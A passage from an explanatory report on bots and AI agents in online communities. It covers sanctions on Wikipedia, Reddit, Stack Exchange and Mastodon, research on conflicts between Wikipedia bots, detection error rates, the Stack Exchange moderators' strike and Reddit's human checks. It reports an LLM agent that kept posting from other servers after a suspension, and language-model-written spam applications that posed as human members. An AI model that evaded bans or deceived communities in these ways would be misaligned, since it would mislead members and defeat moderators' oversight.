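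The appeal proposed that Betacommand return but run no bots for six months, and then be allowed to ask to run them again. Supporters argued that with so many people watching, any misconduct would quickly lead to another block. Most editors who commented opposed the appeal. Several objected that it apologised for incivility and extra accounts but not for the years of automated editing that had caused the ban. One thought new restrictions would only produce new disputes about whether Betacommand was following them. Wikipedia's editing restrictions archive lists Betacommand among editors who have been blocked or inactive for at least two years.

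### Bans on Reddit and Stack Exchange

On Reddit, moderators can ban a bot from their forum for a fixed period or permanently, and its operator can appeal by replying to the ban notice. A ban is about as quick as a Wikipedia block, but it applies only to that forum. To stop the bot across the whole site, the moderators of every forum where it is active have to ban it, or Reddit has to intervene.

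Reddit can suspend an account across the whole site, and the account holder can appeal. Reddit can also revoke a program's API credentials, which stops every account that depends on them but not an agent that works through a web browser. Moderators can uninstall a Developer Platform app from their forum, which stops it there without penalising its developer.

Reddit can also "shadow ban" an account, hiding its posts from other users without telling its owner, as it did to two accounts in Oda and colleagues' award experiment. A spammer may waste weeks posting before noticing the ban and opening another account. But a shadow ban works poorly for an honest operator whose bot has a bug, because the operator doesn't find out that anything is wrong.

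Stack Exchange's moderators can delete a bot's posts and suspend its account for up to a year, and the company can revoke the bot's API key. A suspended account holder can reply to the moderators' message or take the matter to the company. A temporary suspension gives a person time to calm down or learn the rules, but a bot will do the same thing when the suspension ends unless its operator notices and changes the program.

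Neither company has a public procedure like Wikipedia's re-examination, in which members can ask for a bot to lose permission for one task but keep it for others.

### When a bot can change servers

Mastodon's documentation describes three main measures against an individual account:

- **Freeze:** The account holder can no longer use the account, but its posts and profile remain. Administrators can freeze only accounts on their own server.
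- **Limit:** The account can still post, but the server hides it from members who do not follow it. They can still find it by searching.
- **Suspend:** The profile and posts disappear from the server. Administrators can restore the data for 30 days, after which the software permanently deletes it.

By default, the software emails the account holder about the decision and allows one appeal within 20 days. The appeal goes to the moderators of the same server.

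These measures are all local, so the operator of a suspended bot can open an account on another server and contact the same people from there. The first server's administrators can suspend the new account too, but only for their own members.

*What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* describes one suspension, though nobody has independently confirmed the details. Its author, Andy, says it is an agent built on the language model Claude. According to the post, Andy's profile was marked as a bot, and the posts that moderators cited included one explaining that it kept memory files and took direction from an operator. The moderators' reason was that mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, "does not host generative AI accounts".

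The post says Andy still had accounts on seven other servers. According to its list, only the account on toot.wales was confirmed to work, which was enough for the agent to keep posting to the fediverse. Three accounts were waiting for someone to solve a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out, and Andy could not log in to the other three. The list therefore doesn't support the post's claim that most of these servers were fine with Andy's presence. The post also says there was no appeal, although Mastodon's default settings provide one.

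A server that bans all generative AI gives operators a reason not to label their agents as bots, since the label makes them easier to find, while a server that accepts labelled bots encourages operators to use the label. Either policy is reasonable for a server's own members, but operators can choose which server to use, and dishonest operators can ignore the rules on both kinds.

If another server keeps hosting harmful bots, administrators can defederate from it, which stops all its current and future accounts at once. But this also cuts off the server's human members. Defederating from a server with 3,000 people and five troublesome bots would separate all 3,000 from their friends on the administrators' server. Defederation also removes every follow between the two servers, and the software does not restore them if the administrators later change their minds, so people have to find and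 follow one another again.

Administrators can use measures milder than defederation against a whole server. They can reject its images and other files, or limit it, which hides its accounts from people who don't already follow them and turns new follows into requests. These measures suit a server whose administrators are slow but willing to help. Defederation makes more sense if those administrators refuse to act, or if the server hosts almost nothing but bots. Keeping bots on their own server, as botsin.space did, therefore lets other administrators block them without cutting off many people.

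Even after a server defederates from a bot's server, the bot can still read public posts on the blocking server, unless the administrators there change the default setting. A bot that collects posts could keep doing so, although nobody on the blocking server would see its replies.

### Damage and new accounts

Blocking a bot prevents further bad edits but leaves the earlier ones in place. On Wikipedia, the operator is supposed to repair the damage. If the operator has disappeared, someone else has to choose between undoing every edit and checking each one. If 10% of the edits in the overnight example were wrong, undoing all 9,600 would also remove 8,640 good ones. Checking them at one minute each would take 160 hours. Undoing an edit also becomes harder once other people have changed the same passage.

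Bans on Reddit and suspensions on Stack Exchange leave old posts up unless moderators remove them separately. Moderators sometimes leave posts up deliberately, as they did with the Zurich experiment's comments on r/changemyview.

A block also doesn't stop the operator from opening another account. Under Wikipedia's rules on multiple accounts, sanctions normally apply to the person, so a new account used to evade a ban breaks the rules from its first edit. Other editors may undo its edits without debating their quality, but they first have to connect it with the old account. Betacommand's new account, Werieth, had become very active by the time editors made that connection.

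Editors often recognise a banned person by their interests, phrasing and habits. These clues are less reliable for LLM agents, because two agents built on the same model may write alike even if their operators have no connection. Internet addresses are uncertain evidence too. Mastodon's documentation warns administrators that several people may share an address and that addresses change hands, so a block on one operator's new account may shut out somebody else.

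## What two decades of approved bots did to Wikipedia

Disputes like the one over BetacommandBot leave long records, but they are a poor guide to how approved bots usually behave. Researchers have studied Wikipedia's bots more broadly by sorting hundreds of thousands of edits and watching what happens when an important bot goes offline. Almost all of their results date from before 2025 and concern scripts or small machine-learning programs, so they don't describe LLM agents. Still, no other community has such a long record of bots working under formal rules.

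### Nine roles

*LLMs in Wikipedia* lists nine roles that Zheng and colleagues identified among Wikipedia's bots. The job descriptions and examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Role | Typical job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Creates pages | rambot's articles on American towns |
| Fixer | Repairs links, citations or code | BattyBot |
| Connector | Links pages to other wikis or sites | Bots that link articles on the same subject in different languages |
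| Tagger | Marks pages or files that need attention | BetacommandBot's image tags |
| Clerk | Keeps lists and reports up to date | Mathbot's index of mathematics articles |
| Archiver | Stores old discussions | Bots that archive talk pages |
| Protector | Reverts or reports vandalism | ClueBot NG |
| Advisor | Suggests tasks or sources of help | HostBot, which invites newcomers to a question-and-answer forum |
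| Notifier | Sends messages | Bots that deliver newsletters |

A bad protector bot does more harm than a bad fixer bot because it undoes a person's work and may accuse that person of vandalism, rather than just breaking a link that somebody can repair. A good record in one role is therefore weak evidence about another, and much of the reassuring research concerns fixers and connectors.

### Do approved bots fight?

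Bots that work on the same pages can undo each other's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) looked for such conflicts in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010 by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page.

Over the decade, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average for humans was 3. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. But bots also edit far more than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues note that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

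Bots also reverted each other more slowly than people did. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while people often responded within minutes or a day. Among pairs on English Wikipedia with more than five reverts, 43% of the human pairs had a quick, one-sided exchange, compared with 20% of the bot pairs. Bot pairs were more likely to take turns reverting each other, sometimes for years. The researchers suspected this was because operators had no formal way to coordinate their bots, which would be a serious gap in the approval system.

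Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis for seven editions up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, including 561,936 in articles. To work out what the bots had been doing, they read individual cases, then wrote more than 60 search patterns to identify types of work from the bots' edit summaries, and checked random samples of the matches by hand.

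According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, clashed on 3,629 articles within a year. Both were repairing double redirects. A redirect sends readers from an alternative title to the article, but if somebody renames the article, old redirects may lead only to another redirect. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in "Japan–United States relations", and Xqbot pointed an old redirect to the new title. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert, although both bots ran the same code and were only updating redirects after two editors disagreed about the spacing.

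Work on redirects and on links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. The reverted bot responded with its own revert on the same page in only about 6% of cases, and the median revert came 62 days after the original edit. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts. The lower figure comes from 3,007 reverts that took place within 180 days, belonged to a repeated exchange on one page, and had no known routine explanation.

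In March 2013, Addbot carried out a planned job that would have looked like the biggest fight between bots. It reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia to remove links between language editions that Wikidata had made redundant. The Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved the task within two days, and Addbot's operator had also obtained approval from other editions.

A few conflicts between bots were real. FrescoBot shortened certain links in Mathbot's lists, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until somebody noticed and one of the operators fixed their bot. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept putting them back, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages. CyberBot II's operator switched it off and fixed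 the bug after other editors complained.

The conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot shows a weakness of approving each task separately. Each bot's edits were reasonable on their own, so reviewers would have had to consider the two bots together to see the problem.

Geiger and Halfaker are long-standing Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they may have been inclined to judge the system kindly. Edit summaries can also be wrong. For example, CyberBot II's summaries repeatedly described its edits as "rescuing" sources when it was deleting them. But the researchers published their code and samples for others to check, and later work supports their findings. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a small follow-up by the research lab GroupLens on four prolific bots in January 2019, also found that reverts did not indicate conflict. In *Human-machine social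 systems* (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues now accept that reverts between bots rarely indicate conflict.

### When ClueBot NG went down

ClueBot NG reverts new edits that look like vandalism. By mid-2012 it was undoing more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of five seconds, according to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012).

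In the first half of 2011, the bot went offline four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments to compare how quickly damaging edits were reverted with and without the bot. It distinguished reverts by bots, by people using special tools, and by people working without them.

During the bot outages, people eventually reverted the same proportion of edits, but reverting damage took almost twice as long. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013) explains that bots made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the bad edit, and that no other tool took over this early work.

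This is fairly strong evidence, because the outages probably had little to do with how much vandalism people committed in those weeks. But it measures the value of the bot, not of the rules that admitted it, since an unapproved bot with the same program would have been just as fast. The outages also point to a limit of the rules, which can't make a volunteer keep a bot running.

### ClueBot NG's error budget

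ClueBot NG reverts edits that it classifies as vandalism. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, statistical filters score an edit's words and two-word phrases by how strongly they suggest vandalism, and a neural network uses these scores in its final assessment. The operators set how certain the bot must be before it reverts an edit. With a lower threshold, it catches more vandalism but also undoes more good edits.

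In November 2010, during ClueBot NG's second trial, one of its operators wrote on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that the bot's false positive rate was set at 0.25%, which people had generally accepted in exchange for "eliminating over 50% of vandalism". This is in effect an error budget, a rate of mistakes that the community tolerates. The operators later reduced the rate to 0.1%. According to the bot's user page, it catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting, compared with about 55% at the old one.

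A false positive rate is normally the share of all good edits that a program wrongly catches. One editor in the discussion instead took the bot's rate to mean that 0.25% of the edits it caught were good. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical batch of 10,000 edits, 500 of which are vandalism.

| False positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
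|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 275 | about 24 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 200 | about 10 | 5% |

The stricter setting saves 14 good edits but leaves 75 more acts of vandalism for people to find, or about five for every good edit saved. If 1,000 of the 10,000 edits were vandalism, it would leave about eleven for every good edit saved. The stricter setting therefore gives people a fair amount of extra work for each person it avoids wronging.

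The usual 50-edit trial is far too short to check a false-positive limit of 0.25%. By the rule of three, the bot would have to leave about 1,200 good edits alone, with no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that limit. Its operators needed a large collection of edits that people had already classified as vandalism or not. Such a collection would have been hard to put together for BHGbot's task, where the operator and the reviewer could not agree on three pages.

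### Newcomers

A site-wide error rate also doesn't show whose edits are wrongly reverted. ClueBot NG's operator observed that most wrongly reverted edits were of poor quality and shared traits with vandalism, which is also true of many honest first attempts. If newcomers made 10% of all good edits but received 80% of the wrong reverts, an overall rate of 0.25% would mean a rate of 2% for them. A newcomer would then have an 18% chance of at least one wrong revert in ten good edits. The editor who misread the rate sensibly suggested limiting how often the bot could revert the same person.

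Halfaker and colleagues studied how rejection affects newcomers. The number of active editors had peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and begun to fall. The researchers looked at each newcomer's first editing session, a series of edits less than an hour apart, and identified the newcomers who seemed to be trying to contribute. They counted a newcomer as having stayed if that person edited again between two and six months later. They then used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how reverts and other factors affected the chance of staying.

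The proportion of well-meaning newcomers had held steady, but fewer of them were staying. Newcomers whose edits were rejected were more likely to leave, especially if the rejection was made with what the researchers call algorithmic tools. By mid-2008, 75% of new users received their first message from one of these tools.

These findings don't show how much of the harm came from bots, because "algorithmic tools" also include assisted editing with Twinkle and Huggle. The study also wasn't an experiment, so newcomers who made clumsy first edits may have lost interest anyway, although the researchers tried to account for the quality of their work. The finding is still a serious concern for anyone who judges a protector bot only by its accuracy, because even a correct revert may drive away someone who could have learned.

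Wikipedia's approval procedure is poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Applicants must show that a bot's messages are appropriate and informative, but they do not have to show that people come back after receiving them. A short trial could not show whether they do, because it takes at least two months to find out who has stayed.

### Lsjbot and the Cebuano Wikipedia

Lsjbot, Sverker Johansson's article-writing bot, created so many pages that their number was a problem as well as their accuracy. It is an ordinary program and does not use a language model. Most of its articles are about living things or geographical features such as rivers and mountains.

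When the Swedish Wikipedia reached a million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had written 454,000 of them. By 2014 it had created 2.7 million articles in all and could add 10,000 a day.

By January 2019, Lsjbot's article count was 9.5 million, about two thirds in Cebuano and one third in Swedish. The Cebuano share, about 6.3 million, is more than the 5.3 million articles that edition had in 2020, so the count probably includes redirects or articles that editors have since deleted. By February 2020, Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of the Cebuano edition's 29.5 million edits, and none of the edition's ten most active editors was human.

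Critics complained that the short articles lacked meaningful content and a human touch. Johansson replied that without the bot, articles are "mainly written by young, white, male nerds and reflect male interests". This is a reasonable point about volunteers' choice of topics, but millions of articles on species and rivers do little to correct that bias. A better defence is that a short article may be more useful than none to someone who reads Cebuano.

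Lsjbot eventually stopped creating articles in Swedish because, as Johansson put it, "opinions shifted". It also stopped in Waray, a Philippine language, because editors could not reach a consensus on automatic articles. On the Cebuano edition, it was doing only maintenance in 2020.

Requiring consensus gave the Swedish and Waray editors a way to stop the bot, but it is a weak safeguard in a small community, where a handful of people can agree to more articles than they can maintain. Withdrawing consent also leaves the existing articles in place. Editors can revert a bad link repair with a click, but before deleting a million short articles they have to decide which ones are worth keeping.

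### How much credit do the rules deserve?

Approved bots' good record in articles may be due as much to the kind of work they do as to the rules that govern them. A double redirect, for example, has one correct destination, and a bot can find it without weighing sources or judging anyone's intentions. Mistakes are also easy to fix because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page. Mathbot and FrescoBot made conflicting edits for more than two years without doing much harm.

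Bot behaviour also depends on the operators. People who file a public request and answer strangers' questions for weeks are probably more careful than people who don't. Dalgali and Crowston (2020), in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, analysed the project pages of 100 bots and found that approval was related to a bot's usefulness, whether it ran automatically or manually, and value-based decision making. This suggests that the Bot Approvals Group does select among bots, but it doesn't show whether the rules make the selected bots behave better.

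The trend over time is equally ambiguous. On the English Wikipedia, the median time before one bot reverted another rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that stronger bot policies may have reduced quick, hostile exchanges. But they mention another possible cause, the move to Wikidata, which led bots to remove links that other bots had added years earlier. That alone could have raised the median, and they did not test which explanation was right.

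Researchers could separate these causes by comparing Wikipedia's language editions. Bots like Xqbot did the same job on many editions, each of which could set its own bot policy. Researchers could measure a bot's error rate before and after an edition began requiring approval, with editions whose rules didn't change as the control. The program, task and operator would be largely the same throughout, so a drop in errors only where the rules changed would be good evidence that the rules worked.

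The archived trials could also help show whether reviewers improve bots or just pick good ones. If approved bots made fewer errors after review than in their own trials, review probably improved them. If they were better than refused bots from the start and stayed the same, selection would explain more. Researchers could test how much depends on errors being easy to repair by comparing edits to articles with messages to people, which an operator can't really take back.

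Reddit's switch to compulsory approval in November 2025 allows a similar comparison. Researchers could check whether moderators remove fewer posts by newly registered bots than before, though the App label and the closure of the public API followed so soon that the effects may be hard to separate. Sun and colleagues tracked Reddit's bots through the introduction of API charges in 2023, but they measured how much the bots posted, not how much damage they did. On Stack Exchange, researchers could calculate SmokeDetector's error rate from people's verdicts on its reports, but a single well-run bot provides no comparison between rules.

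It is unclear whether anyone has compared rules in this way on Stack Exchange or in the fediverse. The fediverse has the most variety, because some servers require approval and others don't. But operators choose their server, and careful ones may prefer strict servers, so a difference between servers could be due to the operators rather than the rules. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by following the same bots when a server changes its rules, or when the bots have to move to a server with different rules.

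## Finding automated accounts that do not declare themselves

Most research on bots in online communities covers accounts that declare they are automated. Undeclared bots and agents are harder to study and police because no register or label identifies them. Moderators and companies have to infer that an account is automated from the speed and timing of its activity, its network address, its history, and the style and errors of its text.

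### What can give an account away

Speed and timing are the easiest evidence to collect. Posts and edits usually have public timestamps, so any member can notice that an account published two 400-word answers four minutes apart, when typing each one at 40 words a minute would take ten minutes. Site operators can also see how quickly the account opens pages and fills in forms. Posting speed is one of the signs that may prompt a check on Reddit, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. But people also paste in text they prepared earlier, and an agent can wait before posting, as the Zurich team's program did.

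Few people can see the network addresses that accounts post from. Reddit's volunteer moderators cannot, while a Mastodon administrator can see those of the server's own members. On Wikipedia, a small group of vetted volunteers can look up an account's addresses if they suspect abuse. Addresses may show that forty accounts share one connection, or that someone who claims to be a retired teacher always posts from a data centre. But thousands of people at a university may share a few addresses, and many people route their traffic through a data centre for privacy. Addresses also can't distinguish an agent running on its owner's laptop from the owner, because both use the same one.

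An account's history is mostly public, so members can look for oddities such as years of silence followed by daily product recommendations. But Reddit lets people hide past posts from their profiles, and PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports complaints from moderators that bot farms exploit this. One moderator proposed letting only accounts at least a year old hide their posts. Reddit's own detection systems still work on hidden profiles.

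A long history is weak evidence that an account is human, because people sell old accounts. Honest newcomers have no history, so they look like new bots. Upvotes are also for sale. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that an upvote sells for two cents, and estimates that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

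Everyone can read the text an account posts. Sometimes it contains nearly conclusive evidence, such as a chatbot's remark about the date its knowledge ends, but an operator can filter out such phrases with a simple search. Factual errors are harder to filter out and harder to spot. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, a 2023 study of moderating AI-generated content on Reddit, describes confident text with subtle inaccuracies as a threat to communities such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A reader has to know the subject to notice these errors, and they don't prove that an account is automated, because people make subtle mistakes too.

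Style is the least reliable clue, because language models are trained on human writing and many people now ask a chatbot to correct their grammar. Even proof that a model wrote a text would not show that the account is automated. The English Wikipedia's guideline on machine-written text, adopted in March 2026, does not allow sanctions based on style alone. Editors can still remove a paragraph if its sources don't support it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

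### How a good test can accuse more people than bots

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, and 200 of them are undeclared bots. A test that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 180 bots and 196 of the 9,800 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

If *b* is the proportion of accounts that are bots, *s* the proportion of bots that the test catches and *f* the proportion of people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged account is really a bot is:

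*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0196) ≈ 48%

The result depends heavily on how common bots are, which moderators rarely know. The table shows how the same test performs on three hypothetical sites with 10,000 accounts each.

| Bots on the site | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 199 | 82% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 196 | 52% |
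| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 17% |

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would also flag 162 of the 180 flagged bots but only about four of the 196 flagged people. However, 38 of the 200 bots would now go undetected. Two programs that judge writing style are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to combine style with a different kind of evidence, such as timing or a shared address.

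How sure moderators need to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an account is a bot, *C*ₚ the harm of rejecting a person and *C*ᵦ the harm of admitting a bot. Rejecting the account does less expected harm than admitting it only if:

*p* × *C*ᵦ > (1 − *p*) × *C*ₚ, or *p* > *C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *C*ᵦ)

If rejecting a person is nine times as bad as admitting a bot, moderators should be more than 90% sure before they reject anyone. A flag that is right 48% of the time would justify a closer look at the account, but not a ban.

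### Membership applications on a small Mastodon server

*The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* describes the spam problem at woof.group, a Mastodon server for about 600 queer people interested in leather and kink. Its author, Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr), helps run the server. The server asks newcomers to write a sentence or two about their connection to leather and kink. For almost six years, this kept out all but a handful of spam accounts.

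An account called "mrfr" then applied to join. Its application named specific interests and mentioned consent, which matters to the community. Kingsbury thought the wording sounded slightly machine-like, but some real people's applications read the same way, so Kingsbury approved it. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries.

The name was short for Market Research Future, a company that sells such reports. Other "mrfr" accounts had applied to other servers with descriptions tailored to each. On loud.computer, which has seven users, the applicant claimed to be a creative thinker who liked experimental art. Moderators of ni.hil.ist rejected a similar application from an account that claimed to be drawn to irony and existential reflection. Kingsbury strongly suspects that the company or a contractor used a language model to examine each server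 and write a fitting application. The company had not responded to a phone call about it when Kingsbury wrote the post.

Administrators connected the accounts because they shared a name, linked to the same website and used internet addresses in India, where woof.group has few members. The spammer could easily change all of these. Blocking India would have stopped this campaign for a while, but it would also have shut out any real applicants there. Kingsbury also points out that people learn to use em dashes and parallel constructions in school, so these are not proof of automation.

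By the calculation above, approving "mrfr" was a sensible decision, even though it proved wrong. The bot posted one advertisement and took up a few minutes of a moderator's time, whereas a mistaken rejection could have cut a person off from one of the few places where they could talk openly. The balance would change if a bot spent months posting about ordinary life before recommending any products. Such a bot would do more harm, and Kingsbury doubts that moderators could reliably tell it from a member who is fascinated by batteries.

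Stricter entry rules can also keep out legitimate users. Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator, but that would exclude many who need the server most, such as those who are closeted or live far from others like them. In a reply to the post, Tim Bray said that another server, CoSocial.ca, charges $50 a year, which Bray thinks no spammer's business could survive. A fee does not require anyone to identify the bots, but some people can't afford it, and paying by card usually reveals a name.

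Kingsbury leans towards thinking that forums like woof.group will become untenable, perhaps within five or ten years, though this is one moderator's guess after one campaign. The economic argument behind it is more convincing. A spammer can send thousands of applications with little effort and needs only a few to succeed, while volunteers have to read every one.

### The Stack Exchange moderators' strike

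In 2023, a dispute over what counts as evidence led many of Stack Exchange's volunteer moderators to stop work. Some of the network's sites had banned answers from ChatGPT, and moderators had been removing large numbers of answers they believed it had written and suspending the people who posted them. On 29 May, the company privately told them to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general.

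The instruction, which Stack Exchange (2023) later published, ruled out as evidence the results of GPT detectors (programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text), intuition, and similarities in the structure of someone's answers. An unusually fast series of answers could prompt moderators to review their quality but could not justify a suspension. The only admissible evidence was an author's admission, "freely given", and moderators were not to ask for one or trick people into making one. Chatbot phrases that somebody had obviously pasted in could count as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers, as long as the stated reason was quality.

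The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so practically every flag was a false accusation. The detectors flagged 32% of the posts, give or take six percentage points. Counting a post as automated when either of two detectors flagged it raised the error rate to around 50%. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

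A false-positive rate of 12% can make most accusations wrong when most posts are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers come from a language model, and that the combined detectors catch 80 of them. They would also flag 108 of the 900 answers that people wrote, so 108 of the 188 accusations would be false.

The company also worried about who would be accused. It cited research in which detectors misclassified 45–80% of texts by non-native English speakers. All of the detectors agreed on the wrong answer about 19% of the time, so consulting another one would not have protected those writers. The company also found that Pakistan's share of GPT suspensions was 3.6 times its share of participation, while the ratio for the United States was 0.6, a sixfold difference.

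This comparison is weaker evidence than the test on old posts. One commenter objected that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. Another pointed out that only the company could investigate further, because only it could match members to countries in bulk. The detector tests don't show how often moderators are wrong either, since a moderator who also reads the answer and checks the person's earlier posts may make fewer mistakes than the software, or may just trust its result.

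On 30 May, the company published a shorter version in which it asked for a "very strict standard of evidence", according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The difference between the two versions made the dispute worse, because the moderators could not quote the private one when explaining their objections. The strike began on 5 June. In an open letter quoted by Gizmodo, the moderators called the policy "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content" and warned of incorrect information and plagiarism.

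The moderators' announcement, *Academia SE moderation strike*, acknowledged that there would be false positives. Its sole demand was that network-wide policies let the site delete most automatically generated content and message or suspend the people who posted it. The company was concerned about false accusations, each of which hurts one contributor, while the moderators were concerned about wrong answers that stay up and may mislead everyone who finds them through a search engine.

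The company said 11% of moderators had stopped some of their work during the dispute over how to find automated text, Gizmodo reported. On Stack Overflow itself, 15 of the 24 moderators took part, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content*. Charcoal shut down SmokeDetector, its spam-finding bot, for the duration of the strike, DevClass reported. This left the network without one of its best means of finding automated spam.

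By late July, the company had replaced the instruction with an interim policy, and negotiators were moving towards agreement on signs people could use other than an admission. The strike ended in August. The company published the original instruction but reserved the right to keep future enforcement guidelines private where publication would help people evade them. This is reasonable, because anyone who knows the signs can remove them from an answer. But it also makes an accusation harder to contest, because the accused can't check whether the moderators followed their own rules.

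### Reddit's human checks

In March 2026, Reddit announced the App label for declared bots and said it would ask some suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. This procedure largely avoids judging text, and people may use AI to write their posts unless a forum forbids it. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, called such writing "annoying" but part of how people will communicate, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

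Signs of automation trigger the check, which Huffman said would be rare. Likely targets include agents that operate Reddit through a web browser. The detection system also uses reports from users, including comments that simply call another account a bot.

The checks began with passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit was considering other methods. A passkey is a secret key stored on a device or in a password manager. During a check, the website sends the device a random challenge. The device asks the user for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, then signs the challenge with the key. The website can verify the signature without receiving the fingerprint or face scan.

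| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, Face ID or similar | Somebody probably unlocked a device | Whether the same person also confirms other accounts |
| Outside biometric service, such as World ID | A distinct individual completed the check | Whether that individual writes the posts |
| Government ID, through an outside service | Somebody presented an identity document | Whether that person writes the posts |

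Huffman described government ID as the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" method, to be used where laws such as those in the United Kingdom and Australia require it. An account that fails a check may face restrictions.

The main advantage of a passkey check is that wrongly flagged people can clear their names quickly. In the example with 10,000 accounts, each of the 196 people wrongly flagged could do so in about a minute. A bot's operator would also need about a minute per account, so a farm with 100,000 accounts would need almost 1,700 hours of somebody's time to pass. But the owner of a single LLM agent could touch a fingerprint sensor and let the agent carry on. Passkeys are therefore much better suited to stopping large bot farms than to finding the occasional agent with an owner nearby.

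Huffman's announcement also said that Reddit removes an average of about 100,000 accounts a day, many before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land later corrected its article to say that this was a long-standing operation, not an increase. The figure doesn't show how many removals are mistakes. If 1% were, 1,000 people would lose their accounts every day. The figure also doesn't show how many bots remain, though the Zurich experiment gives a small indication, since 13 of its 34 accounts (38%) were still in place after months of posting.

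### Privacy and false alarms

The announcement alarmed many users, some of whom threatened to leave if Reddit ever made ID checks mandatory. They also worried that a mistaken flag might force them to hand over biometric data or a document to get their accounts back. PPC Land cites a user whom Instagram had wrongly identified as a bot. She sent in videos of herself but did not get her account back, and she found no human to appeal to.

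Reddit replied that it wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". It promised to use outside services that would not reveal a user's identity to Reddit, and not to share the user's username or activity with those services. This is a good answer where a passkey is enough, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to show a government document, because they must trust the outside company with it even if Reddit never sees it.

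Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reported that Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed something had to be done about fake content but did not know how to "sell face-scanning to redditors". Users reacted angrily again in December 2026, when Reddit announced wider age checks for accounts it believes belong to minors. *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* (Sanders, 2026) reported that many said they might delete their accounts if they had to provide government ID. Age checks have a different purpose from bot checks, but users who distrust one are unlikely to welcome the other.

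If calling someone a bot can help trigger a check, a group of users could also harass people with unpopular opinions by accusing them repeatedly. Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against this. Reddit could reduce the risk by ignoring further reports for some time after an account passes a check, but this would also protect a bot whose owner had passed the check for it.

### What Reddit has reported since

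In July 2026, Reddit announced that it was using language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account. According to company figures in Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), it was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and revoking close to two million inauthentic votes. Users' exposure to spam was 20% lower in the first quarter than in the previous three months, although Social Media Today describes this as a change from the year before. Reddit can measure exposure only to spam that it eventually recognises, so the figures leave out any agents that its detectors miss.

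Volunteer moderators still made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Bloomberg also spoke to a marketer who helps businesses get their Reddit posts cited by chatbots. She saw the growing risk of suspension as something to "work around" by regularly posting new content, so that some would remain after moderators removed the rest. Better detection makes more work for operations like hers but may not change their strategy.

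In October, Reddit announced that people would have to log in to read the site, partly to curb scraping and other automated traffic, as Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reported. Reddit will then have an account to examine for every reader, but people who have never posted will no longer be able to browse anonymously.

### The closure of Digg

Digg, which had far less data than Reddit, shut down its new site that same March. Once a popular site where members voted on links, Digg had relaunched in beta only a couple of months earlier. On 13 March, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced large staff cuts and blamed an "unprecedented" number of bots.

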